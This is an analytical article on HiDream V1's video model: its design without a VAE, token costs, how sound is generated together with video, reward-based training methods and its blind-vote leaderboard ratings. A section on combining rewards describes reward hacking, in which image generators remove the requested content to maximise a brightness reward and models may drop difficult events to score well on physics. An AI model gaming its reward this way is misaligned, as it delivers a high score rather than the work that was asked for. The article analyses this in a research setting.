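The ERNIE Team did run controlled comparisons on a related question, whether using the same weights for understanding and generating images helps. In a small model, fully shared weights scored 0.291 on OneIG, while separate weights for the two tasks scored 0.345. A model trained only to generate scored 0.390, against 0.314 for one that learned both. Neither comparison fully isolates the effect of sharing, because separate weights double the size of the backbone and the generation-only model used all its training steps for generation. The runs were also short, but they don't suggest that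 sharing improves the images. The case for sharing rests more on simplicity and on the model's ability to understand images, which barely declined.

### What could carry over to video

Some of the design would transfer easily to video, because the text tokens, the mixed attention rule and the clean-image objective don't depend on the output being a still. HiDream.ai also trained the image model on multi-panel storyboards and on film vocabulary, with seven shot sizes, four camera angles and four orientations of the subject. The company says it did this because a good still often serves as the first frame of a clip.

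The handling of reference pictures is more concerning. In image-to-video, the first frame should match the user's photograph, including small details such as the lettering on a cereal box. An encoder like SigLIP-2 is better at capturing what a picture contains than at preserving each detail. *PixelUMM* (Wei, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the need to preserve such details as an important reason why unified models have kept a VAE. HiDream V1 might avoid the problem by placing the photograph's pixels in the sequence as a finished first frame, but HiDream.ai hasn't described how the model handles reference pictures.

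The greatest difficulty is the number of tokens. HiDream.ai gives no patch size in the technical report, but 32 × 32 pixels is a reasonable assumption. According to ComfyUI's AI-generated documentation page *EmptyHiDreamO1LatentImage*, widths and heights must be multiples of 32, and HiUni, which also builds on Qwen3-VL, uses 32 × 32 patches. At that size, a 2,048 × 2,048 image would have 64 × 64 = 4,096 tokens. A 1080p frame would have 60 × 33.75 = 2,025, and ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second would have 607,500.

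That is about 148 times as many tokens as the image and about 22,000 ($148.3^2$) times as many token pairs. Neither ratio depends on the assumed patch size, as long as the image and the video use the same patches. Total computation grows less steeply, because only part of it compares pairs and the rest grows in proportion to the number of tokens. By a rough count, a network with the dimensions of Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter model would need 3,000 times as much computation per step. That is still far too much for a commercial service if a single image takes even a few seconds.

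Having each token cover more of the video would close much of the gap, as would generating a smaller video and enlarging it.

| Output | One token covers | Tokens | Token pairs, relative to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 × 2,048 image | 32 × 32 pixels | 4,096 | 1 |
| 10 s of 1080p at 30 fps | 32 × 32 pixels, 1 frame | 607,500 | 22,000 |
| 10 s of 1080p at 30 fps | 32 × 32 pixels, 4 frames | about 152,000 | 1,400 |
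| 10 s of 960 × 540 at 30 fps | 32 × 32 pixels, 4 frames | about 38,000 | 86 |

Video can need just as many tokens with a VAE. A common arrangement shrinks height and width eightfold and time fourfold, then groups the result into 2 × 2 patches, so each token covers 16 × 16 pixels over 4 frames. That is 1,024 pixel positions, the same number as in a 32 × 32 patch of one frame, so the ten-second clip would again have 607,500 tokens. Video therefore takes a lot of computation with or without a VAE. A model that keeps one also needs stronger compression, a smaller picture or a shortcut in attention, such as having each token attend only to nearby frames and a few distant ones.

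Without a VAE, the obvious way to compress time is to cut the video into blocks that span several frames. Wei and colleagues at NVIDIA and the University of Waterloo built a model that does this, generating video directly in pixels with blocks of 16 × 16 pixels over 4 frames. Their results show that the approach can work, but the clips last four seconds at up to 512 × 512 pixels, which comes to 24,576 tokens. Ten seconds of 1080p at 30 frames per second, cut into the same blocks, would need about 25 times as many.

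Larger blocks also require the network to output more values from each token. A 32 × 32 patch of a single frame holds 3,072 colour values, and a block of the same size over four frames holds 12,288. In image training, Wei and colleagues found that patches of 32 × 32 gave a higher error than patches of 16 × 16, even though the larger patches let the model train on four times as many images per step. A bigger network can make up for part of this. *PixelDiT2* (2026) reports that doubling the parameters of a model with 32 × 32 patches, from 1.08 to 2.16 billion, improved its FID from 1.83 to 1.63 after 400 rounds of training. (FID measures how far generated images are from real ones in their overall statistics, and lower is better.) HiDream.ai has already scaled UiT to more than 200 billion parameters, so it may be better able than most to use large blocks, though a bigger network needs more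 computation for each token.

Patches can also leave visible marks. ComfyUI's *HiDreamO1PatchSeamSmoothing*, another AI-generated page, describes grid-like seams in HiDream-O1-Image's pictures and a tool that hides them by running the model several times on slightly shifted grids and averaging the results. ComfyUI turns the tool on by default for the full model. At its standard setting, the tool doubles the computation for roughly the last fifth of the image generation process. A faint grid would probably be easier to notice in a video than in a photograph if it stayed still while the scene moved, and the extra runs would require far more computation.

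HiDream V1 could combine these methods in several ways. It might process pixels in multi-frame blocks at low resolution and pass the result to an upscaler. Or it might keep UiT's shared transformer and bring back a VAE for the video, which would still fit the name but remove the image model's best-known feature. The image report doesn't show which approach HiDream.ai chose. It also describes no token type for sound, so the company must have extended the published design or added a separate audio component.

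## How published research generates sound with video and trains on rewards

HiDream.ai says that HiDream V1 uses joint audio-video generation and diffusion reinforcement learning. Other developers have published much more about both methods than HiDream.ai has. Their research explains how such methods work, but not which version HiDream V1 uses.

### Where the sound comes from

Suppose a five-second clip shows a drummer hitting a snare drum once, two seconds in. The simplest way to add the sound is to finish the silent video and pass it to a separate audio model, which generates a soundtrack to fit. A user who dislikes the sound can then generate another without changing the picture. But the audio model can't correct the picture. If the stick blurs past the drum without clearly touching it, the model has to guess when the hit happens. Like HiDream.ai, *SkyReels-V4* criticizes such pipelines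 because sound and picture often drift apart.

In joint generation, a model starts with noise for both picture and sound and refines them together. SkyReels-V4 does this with two linked networks, one for each. A developer can also put audio and video tokens in the same sequence and process them with a single network. The bang can then draw on the image of the stick, just as one patch of the picture draws on another. The SkyReels team cites Apollo, another 2026 model, as an example of this single-stream design and credits it with tighter coupling between picture and sound.

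Processing video and sound in a single stream adds few tokens. SkyReels-V4 represents five seconds of sound with 218 tokens, so ten seconds would add 436 to the roughly 607,500 that ten seconds of 1080p video might need. The bigger concern is whether the same weights can handle both kinds of data well. Using separate networks for video and sound avoids that problem and lets a developer start from a video model that already works, but the second network adds computation.

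HiDream V1 probably uses one stream, since UiT is a single transformer and HiDream.ai describes a unified representation. But two linked networks would also fit the press release.

HiDream V1's competitors also generate video and sound jointly. By February 2026 the SkyReels team had listed Veo 3.1, Sora 2, Kling 2.6, Seedance 1.5 and Wan 2.6 as models that generate synchronized sound natively. *Seedance 1.5 pro* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-branch ByteDance model that, like HiDream V1, combines joint generation with reinforcement learning. The later *MAGI-2* (2026), from the start-up Sand.ai, generates up to 30 seconds of 1080p video with sound, compared with HiDream V1's 20 seconds.

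### How SkyReels-V4 links picture and sound

SkyReels-V4 has two transformers of the same design, one for video and one for audio. The team started the video branch from an existing text-to-video model and trained the audio branch from scratch on hundreds of thousands of hours of sound, mostly speech. Both branches receive the instruction from one language model that can also read images, video and audio. A prompt enhancer first rewrites the user's request into a fixed format with separate fields for sound effects, dialogue, singing and background music, much as HiDream V1's planner reportedly does.

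Every layer passes information in both directions. With $a$ for the audio tokens and $v$ for the video tokens, the exchange is

$$a' = a + \text{CrossAttn}(a, v), \qquad v' = v + \text{CrossAttn}(v, a').$$

CrossAttn, short for cross-attention, adds information from the second set of tokens to each token in the first. In the first half of the exchange, the network compares the audio token for the moment of the drum hit with every video token and gives each video token a score. Suppose the patch where the stick meets the drum scores 4, the drummer's shoulder 1 and the wall behind 0. The softmax function turns these scores into weights by dividing $e^4$, $e^1$ and $e^0$ by their sum, which gives 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The network then adds information from the three patches to the audio token in those proportions, so nearly all of it comes from the patch where the stick meets the drum.

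In the second half, the video tokens look up the updated audio. If the audio estimate contains a sharp bang at this moment, the patches around the stick can shift towards a clean contact. This exchange happens in every layer and at every round of denoising. If an early estimate puts the bang slightly after the hit, later rounds can therefore move either one, whereas an audio model working on a finished video can move only the bang.

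The two branches also need a common time scale, because they divide time differently. Five seconds of compressed video has 21 time positions, while the audio has 218. The hit at two seconds falls at video position $2/5 \times 21 = 8.4$ and audio position $2/5 \times 218 = 87.2$. Without scaling, the audio token would appear to come long after the end of the video. SkyReels-V4 therefore multiplies the audio positions by $21/218 \approx 0.0963$, which moves the hit's audio position to $87.2 \times 0.0963 \approx 8.4$, the same as its video position.

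This sets the timing of the bang only approximately. Each video position covers about 0.24 seconds, roughly ten times as long as an audio token and much longer than a drum hit. The network has to infer the exact moment from the content stored at that position.

During training, the team adds noise to a real clip's picture and sound at the same stage $t$, and each branch learns to output the direction from the noise back to the clean data. The loss adds the two errors:

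$$L = \lVert \hat{u}_v - (z_v - \varepsilon_v) \rVert^2 + \lVert \hat{u}_a - (z_a - \varepsilon_a) \rVert^2.$$

Here $z$ is the clean video or audio, $\varepsilon$ is the noise, and $\hat{u}$ is the network's output. No term in this loss measures synchronization, but the model learns it because a noisy image of a drumstick helps predict when the bang occurs, and the noisy sound of the bang helps predict where the drumstick is.

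That only works if the training clips are in sync. For clips with speech or singing, the SkyReels team checked this with SyncNet, a network that compares images of a mouth with the sound. The team kept clips with an offset of at most 3 (presumably video frames) in either direction and a confidence above 1.5. SyncNet can't check impacts such as drum hits, so for those the model depends on the original footage being in sync.

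SkyReels-V4 also reduces the computation needed for 1080p video. The main model generates the whole clip at low resolution, plus a few keyframes at high resolution, and a second network fills in the rest. This network skips most token pairs, which cuts the computation for attention to about a third. HiDream V1 may do something similar, but SkyReels-V4 relies on a VAE and HiDream.ai's image model doesn't have one.

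### How much joint generation helps

The SkyReels team used human judges to test synchronization. Fifty professionals from video production, audio engineering and content creation rated clips made from more than 2,000 prompts, on a five-point scale and in side-by-side comparisons. The test compared SkyReels with Veo 3.1, Kling 2.6, Seedance 1.5 Pro and Wan 2.6. Synchronization, one of five categories, covered lip movements, sound effects, the fit between music and mood, and whether a sound came from the right place in the picture.

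In a test run by its own developer, SkyReels-V4 had the highest overall average. The developer describes the model's lead in synchronization as "relatively modest" and says its clearest strengths were motion and prompt following.

The larger problem is that all four competitors also generate picture and sound together, so the test can't show how much better joint generation is than adding sound later. That would require producing sound both ways with one video model and the same prompts, then measuring the gap in milliseconds between each visible impact and its noise. Neither the SkyReels team nor HiDream.ai reports such a comparison, so their case for joint generation rests mainly on its mechanism. The mechanism is good, but a well-trained model that adds sound later might come close to it when the impact is clearly visible.

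### Turning denoising into decisions

Developers use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring clips more likely. They treat a denoising run as a series of choices whose probabilities training can raise or lower.

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a denoising run as a trajectory $x_T, x_{T-1}, \dots, x_0$, from pure noise to the finished sample. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the current noisy clip, the instruction and the stage of denoising. The action is the move to the next, slightly cleaner clip, and the reward comes only at the end. Bourdrez, Vérine and Cappé (2026), in *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar formulation to learn better settings for the procedure that runs the denoising network, without changing the network itself.

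Many current generators follow a fixed path, so the same starting noise always leads to the same clip. That leaves nothing to reinforce, because each step has only one possible outcome. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRECISE*, explain that the usual remedy is to make the path random by adding some fresh noise at each step. The next value is then

$$x_{\text{next}} = \mu + \sigma z,$$

where $\mu$ is the value the network's output leads to, $z$ is a random draw and $\sigma$ sets the amount of randomness. Every possible step now has a probability, which falls as the step gets further from $\mu$.

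In the image model's example, a pixel was due to move from −0.1 to −0.076. Randomness might take it to −0.070 instead. If the finished clip scores well, training adjusts the network so that $\mu$ in this situation moves towards −0.070, and if the clip scores badly, $\mu$ moves away. This means almost nothing for a single pixel, but over all the pixels, all the steps and thousands of clips, the random differences that good clips have in common add up.

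### Comparing clips within a group

Training also has to decide what counts as a good score. A 7 out of 10 may be excellent for a cat breaking a glass and poor for a cat asleep. Older methods train an additional network to predict the expected score. As *WorldCompass* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for world models, explains, GRPO (group relative policy optimization) avoids this by using the mean and variance of a group of outputs. The system generates several clips from the same request and gives clip $i$, with reward $r_i$, the advantage

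$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}.$$

Here is an invented group of four clips for "cat knocks the glass off".

| Clip | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Glass falls and breaks, crash on time | 9 | +1.00 |
| Glass falls and breaks, crash slightly late | 7 | +0.33 |
| Glass falls but bounces like rubber | 7 | +0.33 |
| Paw passes through the glass | 1 | −1.67 |

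The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 3, so the first clip gets $(9 - 6)/3 = 1$. Training makes the steps behind the first three clips more likely and those behind the fourth less likely. The bouncing glass gets a positive advantage only because the fourth clip scores so low. Once the model improves enough to avoid such failures, a 7 would fall below the mean, and training would make the steps behind that clip less likely.

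Because the calculation divides by the standard deviation, four rewards of 7.03, 7.01, 7.01 and 6.95 would give exactly the same advantages as those in the table. When the clips are about equally good, small random errors in the reward model can therefore affect training as strongly as real differences do.

GRPO also gives the whole clip one advantage, which applies to every denoising step, including those that did not contribute to a mistake. In *DiffusionNFT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) point to other drawbacks, such as restrictions on which denoising procedures the approach can use. Their alternative adds noise to finished images, regardless of the denoising steps that produced them, and trains the network towards the high-scoring images and away from the low-scoring ones.

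The conference version, *DiffusionNFT* (2026), reports that this raised a model's GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 training steps. FlowGRPO, which applies GRPO to the denoising path, reached 0.95 after more than 5,000 steps. For comparison, HiDream.ai's largest image model scores 0.92. A model that started at 0.24 is unlikely to have become a better image generator overall than HiDream.ai's, so the result also shows how much reward training can raise the score on one test.

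HiDream.ai doesn't say whether it used GRPO, a method like DiffusionNFT, or something else for HiDream V1.

### Combining rewards, and exploiting them

A weighted average is the simplest way to combine the scores that HiDream.ai's reward model gives a clip. The company hasn't published its weights, which determine how much each score counts toward the total.

| Clip | Picture | Meaning | Movement | Physics | Sound | Average |
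|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat knocks the glass off, but the water moves oddly | 7 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 6.8 |
| Cat sits beside the glass and nothing falls | 10 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 9 | 7.2 |

The second clip wins even though it doesn't show the requested event, because a still scene is easy to render and breaks no physical laws. Counting meaning three times puts the first clip ahead, 7.4 to 6.0, but too much weight on meaning could give high scores to ugly or impossible clips that contain everything in the prompt. Training on plausibility could therefore lead a model marketed for its physics to leave out difficult events instead of getting better at them. Nothing published shows that this happened to HiDream V1, but a test of its physics should check whether the requested event occurs.

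Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) demonstrates it with FLUX.1, an image generator. One reward was the average brightness inside a circle at the top right of the picture, minus the average brightness outside it. As the system generated a picture of a welder, the researchers nudged each denoising step in the direction that raised this reward. The system made the circle brighter, as intended, but did so by removing the welder. When the researchers damped the nudges, the picture scored highly and kept the welder.

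A crude brightness formula is prone to this sort of failure, but the researchers also tried ImageReward, a model trained to predict human preferences. In one case where the picture should have included a brush, the ordinary and strongly nudged outputs either looked unnatural or had no visible brush, and the damped version did better. So a reward based on human taste, the kind HiDream.ai says it built, didn't reliably protect the picture's content.

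These experiments steered a finished model during generation without changing its weights. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so an exploit learned in training would also affect later requests.

### The three papers linked to HiDream V1

The three papers that 智东西 links to HiDream V1's reward training, DMSampler, DiffusionCompass and EvoID, appeared in 2026 at ICML, ECCV and CVPR respectively.

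DMSampler reduces the computation needed for reward training. Most of that computation goes into generating clips to score, since each clip takes about 50 denoising steps. *Distillation Models are Good Samplers for Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, which introduces DMSampler, cuts this to 4 to 8 steps by using a fast, or distilled, copy of the model, like the Dev version of HiDream.ai's image model. The model being trained handles the early steps, which matter most, and the copy does the rest. A batch of 32 clips would then need 128 to 256 network runs instead of 1,600.

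The copy can drift away from the main model it stands in for, and training would then reward behavior that the main model doesn't have. To prevent this, DMSampler alternates between improving the main model and retraining the copy to match it. The retraining reuses high-scoring samples so that the copy keeps what the main model has learned.

The researchers tested DMSampler on generating images and video from text. They report better results on text rendering, GenEval and the video benchmark VBench while using substantially fewer GPU hours, but the abstract gives no scores. The paper's code link belongs to HiDream.ai, which makes this the best-supported of the three connections. A company training a video model with rewards would find such a method useful whatever the model's architecture.

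*EvoID* aims to keep a person's face the same throughout a video. Models that learn only by imitation tend to copy the reference photograph too rigidly, so the face is right but the person hardly moves. *EvoID* uses reinforcement learning to balance likeness against natural movement.

An outside summary of *EvoID* (2026) describes its training procedure. For each reference face and prompt, the system generates eight videos from different starting noise. Seven automatic measures score the videos on likeness, agreement with the text, and quality, and a multimodal language model adds an overall preference score. The language model also rates how much emphasis each of these three areas needs. For example, if the ratings are 1, 1 and 3, adding a smoothing constant of 1 to each gives shares of 2/8, 2/8 and 4/8. The system blends these shares with preset weights, so the emphasis can change during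 training.

EvoID then moves the model towards high-scoring videos and away from low-scoring ones, much as DiffusionNFT does. To limit reward hacking, it penalizes the model for diverging too far from its original version or from a frozen text-to-video teacher model.

The experiment started from VACE-14B, an open video model, and used 291 faces. Training ran for 200 steps of 32 videos each and took about 36 hours on 36 H100 chips, or roughly 1,300 chip-hours. The test used 60 face-and-prompt pairs from OpenS2V-Eval, a public benchmark that produces a total score. The researchers also introduced EvoScore, a measure in which a multimodal language model judges the video.

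| Version | Total score | EvoScore |
|---|---|---|
| VACE-14B before reward training | 0.658 | 0.544 |
| Automatic measures, equal weights | 0.685 | 0.627 |
| The same, with the frozen teacher | 0.706 | 0.663 |
| Preset weights, with the teacher | 0.715 | 0.664 |
| Preference score added | 0.685 | 0.675 |
| Changing weights added | 0.704 | 0.682 |
| EvoScore added as a reward | 0.687 | 0.718 |

Reward training clearly improved on the starting model, and the teacher helped on both measures. The commercial model Hailuo had a total score of 0.653 and an EvoScore of 0.588. The EvoScore of 0.718 in the last row, which the abstract presents as a new record, came from a version trained on EvoScore. That version's total score fell from 0.704 to 0.687, and its face similarity fell from 0.745 to 0.675. The summary describes this as a move away from rigid copying, which is plausible, but the rise in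 EvoScore alone doesn't confirm it. The version without that reward had an EvoScore of 0.682, which is the fairer figure and still higher than Hailuo's.

These gains may not carry over to HiDream V1. The researchers built EvoID on VACE-14B rather than UiT, used a teacher model from Alibaba's Wan family, and tested it only on videos of people.

Only the name and stated purpose of DiffusionCompass, controlling output quality, are known. 智东西 gives no method, experiment or scores for it.

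DMSampler's reported tests and EvoID's rewards don't involve sound, so they don't show how HiDream.ai scores sound. A lip-sync checker like SyncNet would be a natural choice for speech, but a reward for a drum hit or breaking glass would need another way to find the moment of impact in the frames.

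## What blind-vote rankings show

HiDream.ai launched HiDream V1 with two third-party rankings. 凤凰网科技 reported on 15 September that the model placed fourth on Artificial Analysis' image-to-video board with audio and eighth on Arena's image-to-video board. HiDream.ai repeated both ranks two days later in its press release, *全球AI视频模型第一梯隊再添中國力量*, and said the model was entering each ranking for the first time. Neither account gives a score, margin of error or vote count, and neither do the articles 智东西 and DoNews published on 18 September.

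The rankings are better evidence than the company's descriptions, because people outside HiDream.ai cast the votes. But a rank only shows how many models were ahead on a particular day. A model in fourth place may be almost level with the leader, or may lose to it most of the time.

### How votes become ratings

Both sites show a voter two clips, hide the names of the models that made them, and ask which is better. A rating system then turns a large number of these choices into one score per model. The gap between two scores predicts how often voters will prefer one model to the other:

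$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}.$$

If two models have the same score, each should get half the votes when they are compared. A lead of 10 points predicts 51% of the votes for the higher-scoring model, 50 points 57%, 100 points 64% and 400 points 91%.

The formula comes from the Elo system in chess, which adjusts the players' ratings after every game. *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* says that Artificial Analysis instead fits all the votes at once with a Bradley-Terry model and then converts the result to an Elo scale. In this model, each competitor has a positive strength $s$, and A beats B with probability $s_A/(s_A + s_B)$. Setting $R = 400 \log_{10} s$ turns this into the formula above. The fitted strengths are the ones that make the recorded votes most probable.

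In an invented example with three models and 100 votes on each pair, A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each by 60 to 40. The first two results alone would put A about 70 points ahead of B, and B about 70 ahead of C. A would then be 141 points ahead of C and should get 69 votes against it, but it got only 60. The best-fitting ratings put about 47 points between neighbours, which predicts 57 votes for A over B, 57 for B over C, and 63 for A over C, all slightly wrong. C might be unusually good at something A does badly, such as fast movement, and a single rating per model can't represent that.

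The scale's zero point is arbitrary. On 24 August, the anchor for Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* was Seedance 1.5 pro, fixed at 1,000. By 26 October, it was Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro). Scores from the two dates can't be compared directly, and neither set can be compared with Arena's.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) mentions a Bradley-Terry fit for the text, vision, search and document boards, but doesn't cover how Arena rates video models. The video scores look like the same kind of number, so the Bradley-Terry formula should give a fair estimate of how often one video model beats another.

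### HiDream V1 on Arena

Arena added an entry called "hidream-o1-video" on 14 September, the day before the announcement, and another called "hidream-o1-video-1.0" on 30 September. Later copies of the board have only one HiDream entry, and Arena doesn't explain the change. The second entry may have been the same model under a new label, or HiDream.ai may have supplied a newer version. The eighth-place ranking at launch belongs to the first entry, but the published scores all date from after the second was added, so the ranking and the scores may not describe exactly the same model.

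A copy of the board saved on 30 October has the model in seventh place, with 1,456 points from 6,488 votes and a margin of 8 points either way (Arena gives its possible rank as anywhere from sixth to tenth). That margin is about what the number of votes would lead one to expect. For $n$ votes against evenly matched opponents, the 95% margin is roughly

$$1.96 \times \frac{400}{\ln 10} \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{681}{\sqrt{n}},$$

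which comes to 8.5 points for 6,488 votes. Halving it would take four times as many votes, or about 26,000. The model in eighth place, from SpaceXAI, had the same rounded score of 1,456, so the move from eighth at launch to seventh in October may mean nothing at all.

By 1 December HiDream V1 ranked tenth of 51 models, with 1,457 points. It had gained a point, but it had dropped three places because Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, Kling 4.0 and SkyReels V4 had joined the board above it. The table below combines Arena's scores and costs with release months from Artificial Analysis, where available. The last column applies the Elo formula to the scores.

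| Rank | Model | Released in 2026 | Score | Median cost per video | Expected share of votes against HiDream V1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | Not given | 1,510 | $0.70 | 58% |
| 2 | Kling 4.0 | November, judging by its label | 1,498 | $1.54 | 56% |
| 3 | MiniMax H3 | July | 1,495 | $1.30 | 55% |
| 4 | Seedance 2.5 (720p) | July | 1,495 | $2.31 | 55% |
| 5 | Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | August | 1,488 | $1.00 | 54% |
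| 6 | Wan 3.0 | August | 1,483 | $2.00 | 54% |
| 7 | Seedance 2.0 (720p) | March | 1,479 | $1.51 | 53% |
| 8 | SkyReels V4 | March | 1,477 | $1.20 | 53% |
| 9 | Gemini Omni Flash | May | 1,466 | $1.00 | 51% |
| 10 | HiDream V1 | September | 1,457 | $0.97 | – |

If 100 voters each compared a clip from the leader with one from HiDream V1, about 42 would prefer HiDream's. That is a respectable result for a start-up competing with Google, ByteDance and Alibaba, and it supports the company's claim to be competitive. But two of the models ranked above HiDream V1 came out about six months earlier, so the result doesn't suggest that it is ahead of its time. One of them, Seedance 2.0, was 19 points ahead in October. The combined margin of error is about 11 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

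Part of any Arena score may come from settings rather than the model. Arena ranks silent clips and clips with sound on the same board, and Google's Veo 3 has an entry of each type. The October copy of the board names only the companies, but its order matches December's once the three newcomers are removed. If the entries correspond, Veo 3 scored 1,331 with sound and 1,258 without. With that 73-point gap, voters would choose the version with sound about 60% of the time. Resolution also seems to matter, since Grok Imagine Video scored 1,415 at 720p and 1,385 at 480p.

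These differences are about as large as those between the top ten models. Sound probably helps HiDream V1 a good deal against older, silent models, but much less against its closest rivals, which also generate sound. Arena lists both Seedance models at 720p and gives no resolution for HiDream V1. If its clips were 1080p, they may have had a small advantage over Seedance's.

### What the model costs for its score

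HiDream V1 has the fifth-lowest median cost among the top 15 models on the December board. Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash is the only cheaper model among the nine ranked above it.

Arena publishes a Pareto frontier of the models that no other model beats on both score and cost. HiDream V1 isn't on it, because Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash scores 53 points higher and costs 28% less. Without that model, HiDream V1 would be on the frontier at December's prices, but only narrowly, because the original Gemini Omni Flash scores 9 points higher and costs only three cents more.

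Costs per video can also mislead. On Arena, a Seedance 2.5 clip costs less than twice as much as one from MiniMax H3, but their prices per minute on Artificial Analysis differ by a factor of seven. Arena's figures are enough to place HiDream V1 among the cheaper strong models, but someone choosing between it and a model at $1.00 would need prices for clips of the same length and resolution.

### Two sets of blind votes

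Both rankings come from blind votes, although the press release describes one as a standardised benchmark and the other as a user vote. DoNews goes further than the company and calls the two rankings a form of cross-validation, saying that one site is closer to the user's experience and the other offers a professional assessment.

In August, Artificial Analysis said its image-to-video ratings came from users' votes. By 26 October, it said the ratings with audio use only votes from its private evaluators. Agreement between the sites is still useful because different people voted, but it only confirms that viewers like the clips.

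Artificial Analysis standardises much of what happens before the vote, as the press release says. The site's current rules, which may differ in detail from September's, set a default of ten seconds at 1080p and 24 frames per second. Image-to-video with sound has 1,000 prompts, each with its own starting image. The site spreads them evenly over ten uses, such as advertising and animation, and ten capabilities, such as camera control and lip sync. Evaluators can vote only after each clip has played for at least eight seconds. The site asks them to wear headphones and adjusts every clip to a similar loudness so that no model wins by being louder.

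Artificial Analysis turns on prompt enhancement when a model's developer recommends it, so HiDream V1's planner could well have contributed to its result. But the ten-second default would prevent the model from choosing its own clip length, one of the main features HiDream.ai advertises.

### How good was fourth place?

The missing score matters because the gap between third and fourth place can be wide. On Artificial Analysis's image-to-video board of 24 August, three weeks before the launch, Seedance 2.0 led with 1,191 points, followed by MiniMax H3 with 1,184, Gemini Omni Flash with 1,182 and Grok Imagine Video 1.5 with 1,111. A newcomer could have taken fourth place with any score between 1,111 and 1,182. With a score near 1,182 it would have been almost level with Seedance 2.0, but with one near 1,111 it would have lost to Seedance 2.0 in about 61% of votes.

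Arena's scores suggest the lower end. HiDream V1 was tied there in October with the SpaceXAI model next to it, evidently Grok Imagine Video 1.5. If evaluators at Artificial Analysis also found the two about equal, HiDream V1 would have entered near 1,111, enough for fourth or fifth. That makes the company's claim believable, but the model was probably some way behind the leading three. This is a rough estimate, because the two sites use different prompts and voters, and other models may have joined the Artificial Analysis board between 24 August and the launch.

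Seedance 2.5, an important competitor, was probably missing from the Artificial Analysis ranking when HiDream V1 launched. On 26 October, Artificial Analysis listed it among the models added in the previous 30 days, which would be after the launch. When DoNews wrote that HiDream V1 came close behind MiniMax H3 and Seedance on that ranking, the Seedance model was most likely the March version. Arena had added Seedance 2.5 on 17 August, so it was included in the ranking that placed HiDream V1 eighth.

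### Why the model is missing from the October board

Artificial Analysis does not name HiDream V1 on its board of 26 October. The board lists 23 models, none with a September release date. Six rows have no model name, but the page identifies one of them elsewhere as MiniMax H3. The other five were released in March or August. Their release months, and all but one of their prices, match those of five open-weights models on the August board: MAGI-2 Preview and four from Lightricks. HiDream V1 is a closed model released in September, so it is very unlikely to be one of them.

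Artificial Analysis doesn't explain the absence, but much of the board changed. Of the 31 models listed in August, 14 are gone from the October version, including SkyReels V4, which had been eighth, as well as older and weaker models. Votes per model also fell. Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro), for example, went from 14,773 to 5,211. The site seems to have rebuilt the board with fewer models and a smaller set of votes.

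Artificial Analysis says its text-to-video board now counts only votes between models on the current list, "so a few models leave the leaderboard". A similar rule may have removed HiDream V1 from the image-to-video board. Limited access could also be the reason, since the site aims to cover services that are public or will become so, and HiDream V1 was in internal testing when it launched. Neither reason would be evidence that its clips were poor.

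According to the October page, a new version of the board, v2.1, would have "a more comprehensive model selection". By 3 December, the site's methodology page described v2.1 as the current version, so HiDream V1 may return or may already have returned. For now, the evidence for the fourth place is HiDream.ai's statement and press reports that repeat it.

### Ranks that overlap

The October board still helps readers judge how reliable any single rank is, because Artificial Analysis publishes a range of possible ranks for each model.

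| Rank | Model | Score | 95% interval | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MiniMax H3 (768p) | 1,140 | 1,124–1,156 | 1–6 |
| 2 | FLUX 3 Max (720p) | 1,138 | 1,123–1,153 | 1–6 |
| 3 | Seedance 2.5 | 1,138 | 1,121–1,155 | 1–7 |
| 4 | Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | 1,132 | 1,115–1,149 | 1–7 |
| 5 | Wan 3.0 | 1,127 | 1,111–1,143 | 1–7 |
| 6 | MiniMax H3 Max | 1,125 | 1,108–1,142 | 1–7 |
| 7 | Seedance 2.0 | 1,121 | 1,103–1,139 | 2–7 |
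| 8 | FLUX 3 | 1,086 | 1,070–1,102 | 8 |

The model in fourth place was 8 points behind the leader, which corresponds to an expected vote of about 51 to 49. The margin on that difference is roughly 23 points ($\sqrt{16^2 + 17^2}$), so the fourth model could easily be the better one. The 35-point gap between seventh and eighth has a margin of about 24, so it is probably real. The top seven models therefore form a group that the votes can't reliably put in order, followed by a clear step down. Fourth place on this board would put a model in the leading group, while on the August board it was the first place below the leading group.

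Artificial Analysis calculates the intervals as if every vote were independent, and notes that they may be slightly too narrow if votes by the same evaluator or on the same prompt tend to go the same way. For instance, an evaluator who strongly dislikes one model's style will vote against it repeatedly, and each vote counts as independent evidence.

### Text-to-video and video editing

HiDream.ai says HiDream V1 accepts text, images and video, but both launch rankings cover only image-to-video. As of 26 October, Arena had not added the model to any other video board. Competitors MiniMax H3, Seedance 2.5 and Wan 3.0 were all on Arena's boards for text-to-video, image-to-video and video editing.

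A good image-to-video rank doesn't guarantee a good one for text-to-video. On 16 June, for example, Alibaba's HappyHorse 1.0 and Seedance 2.0 were tied for first on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, with 1,211 points each. On the Artificial Analysis image-to-video board in August, HappyHorse was 107 points behind Seedance, a gap that predicts it would get only about 35% of the votes between them. The rankings are two months apart, but both models had been out since the spring.

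Such differences arise because the tasks require different things of a model. In text-to-video, the model has no photograph to start from, so it must also invent the look of the scene. In editing, it must change one thing in an existing clip and leave the rest alone. HiDream V1 might do well at either task, but its image-to-video votes don't measure that.

### What voters don't measure

Physics is a small part of these ratings. As one of the ten capabilities in Artificial Analysis' prompt set, it is the main subject of about a tenth of the prompts. The site also publishes a separate ranking for each capability once it has enough votes. A high physics ranking would be more relevant to HiDream.ai's central claim than an overall rank, but the company didn't cite a physics ranking.

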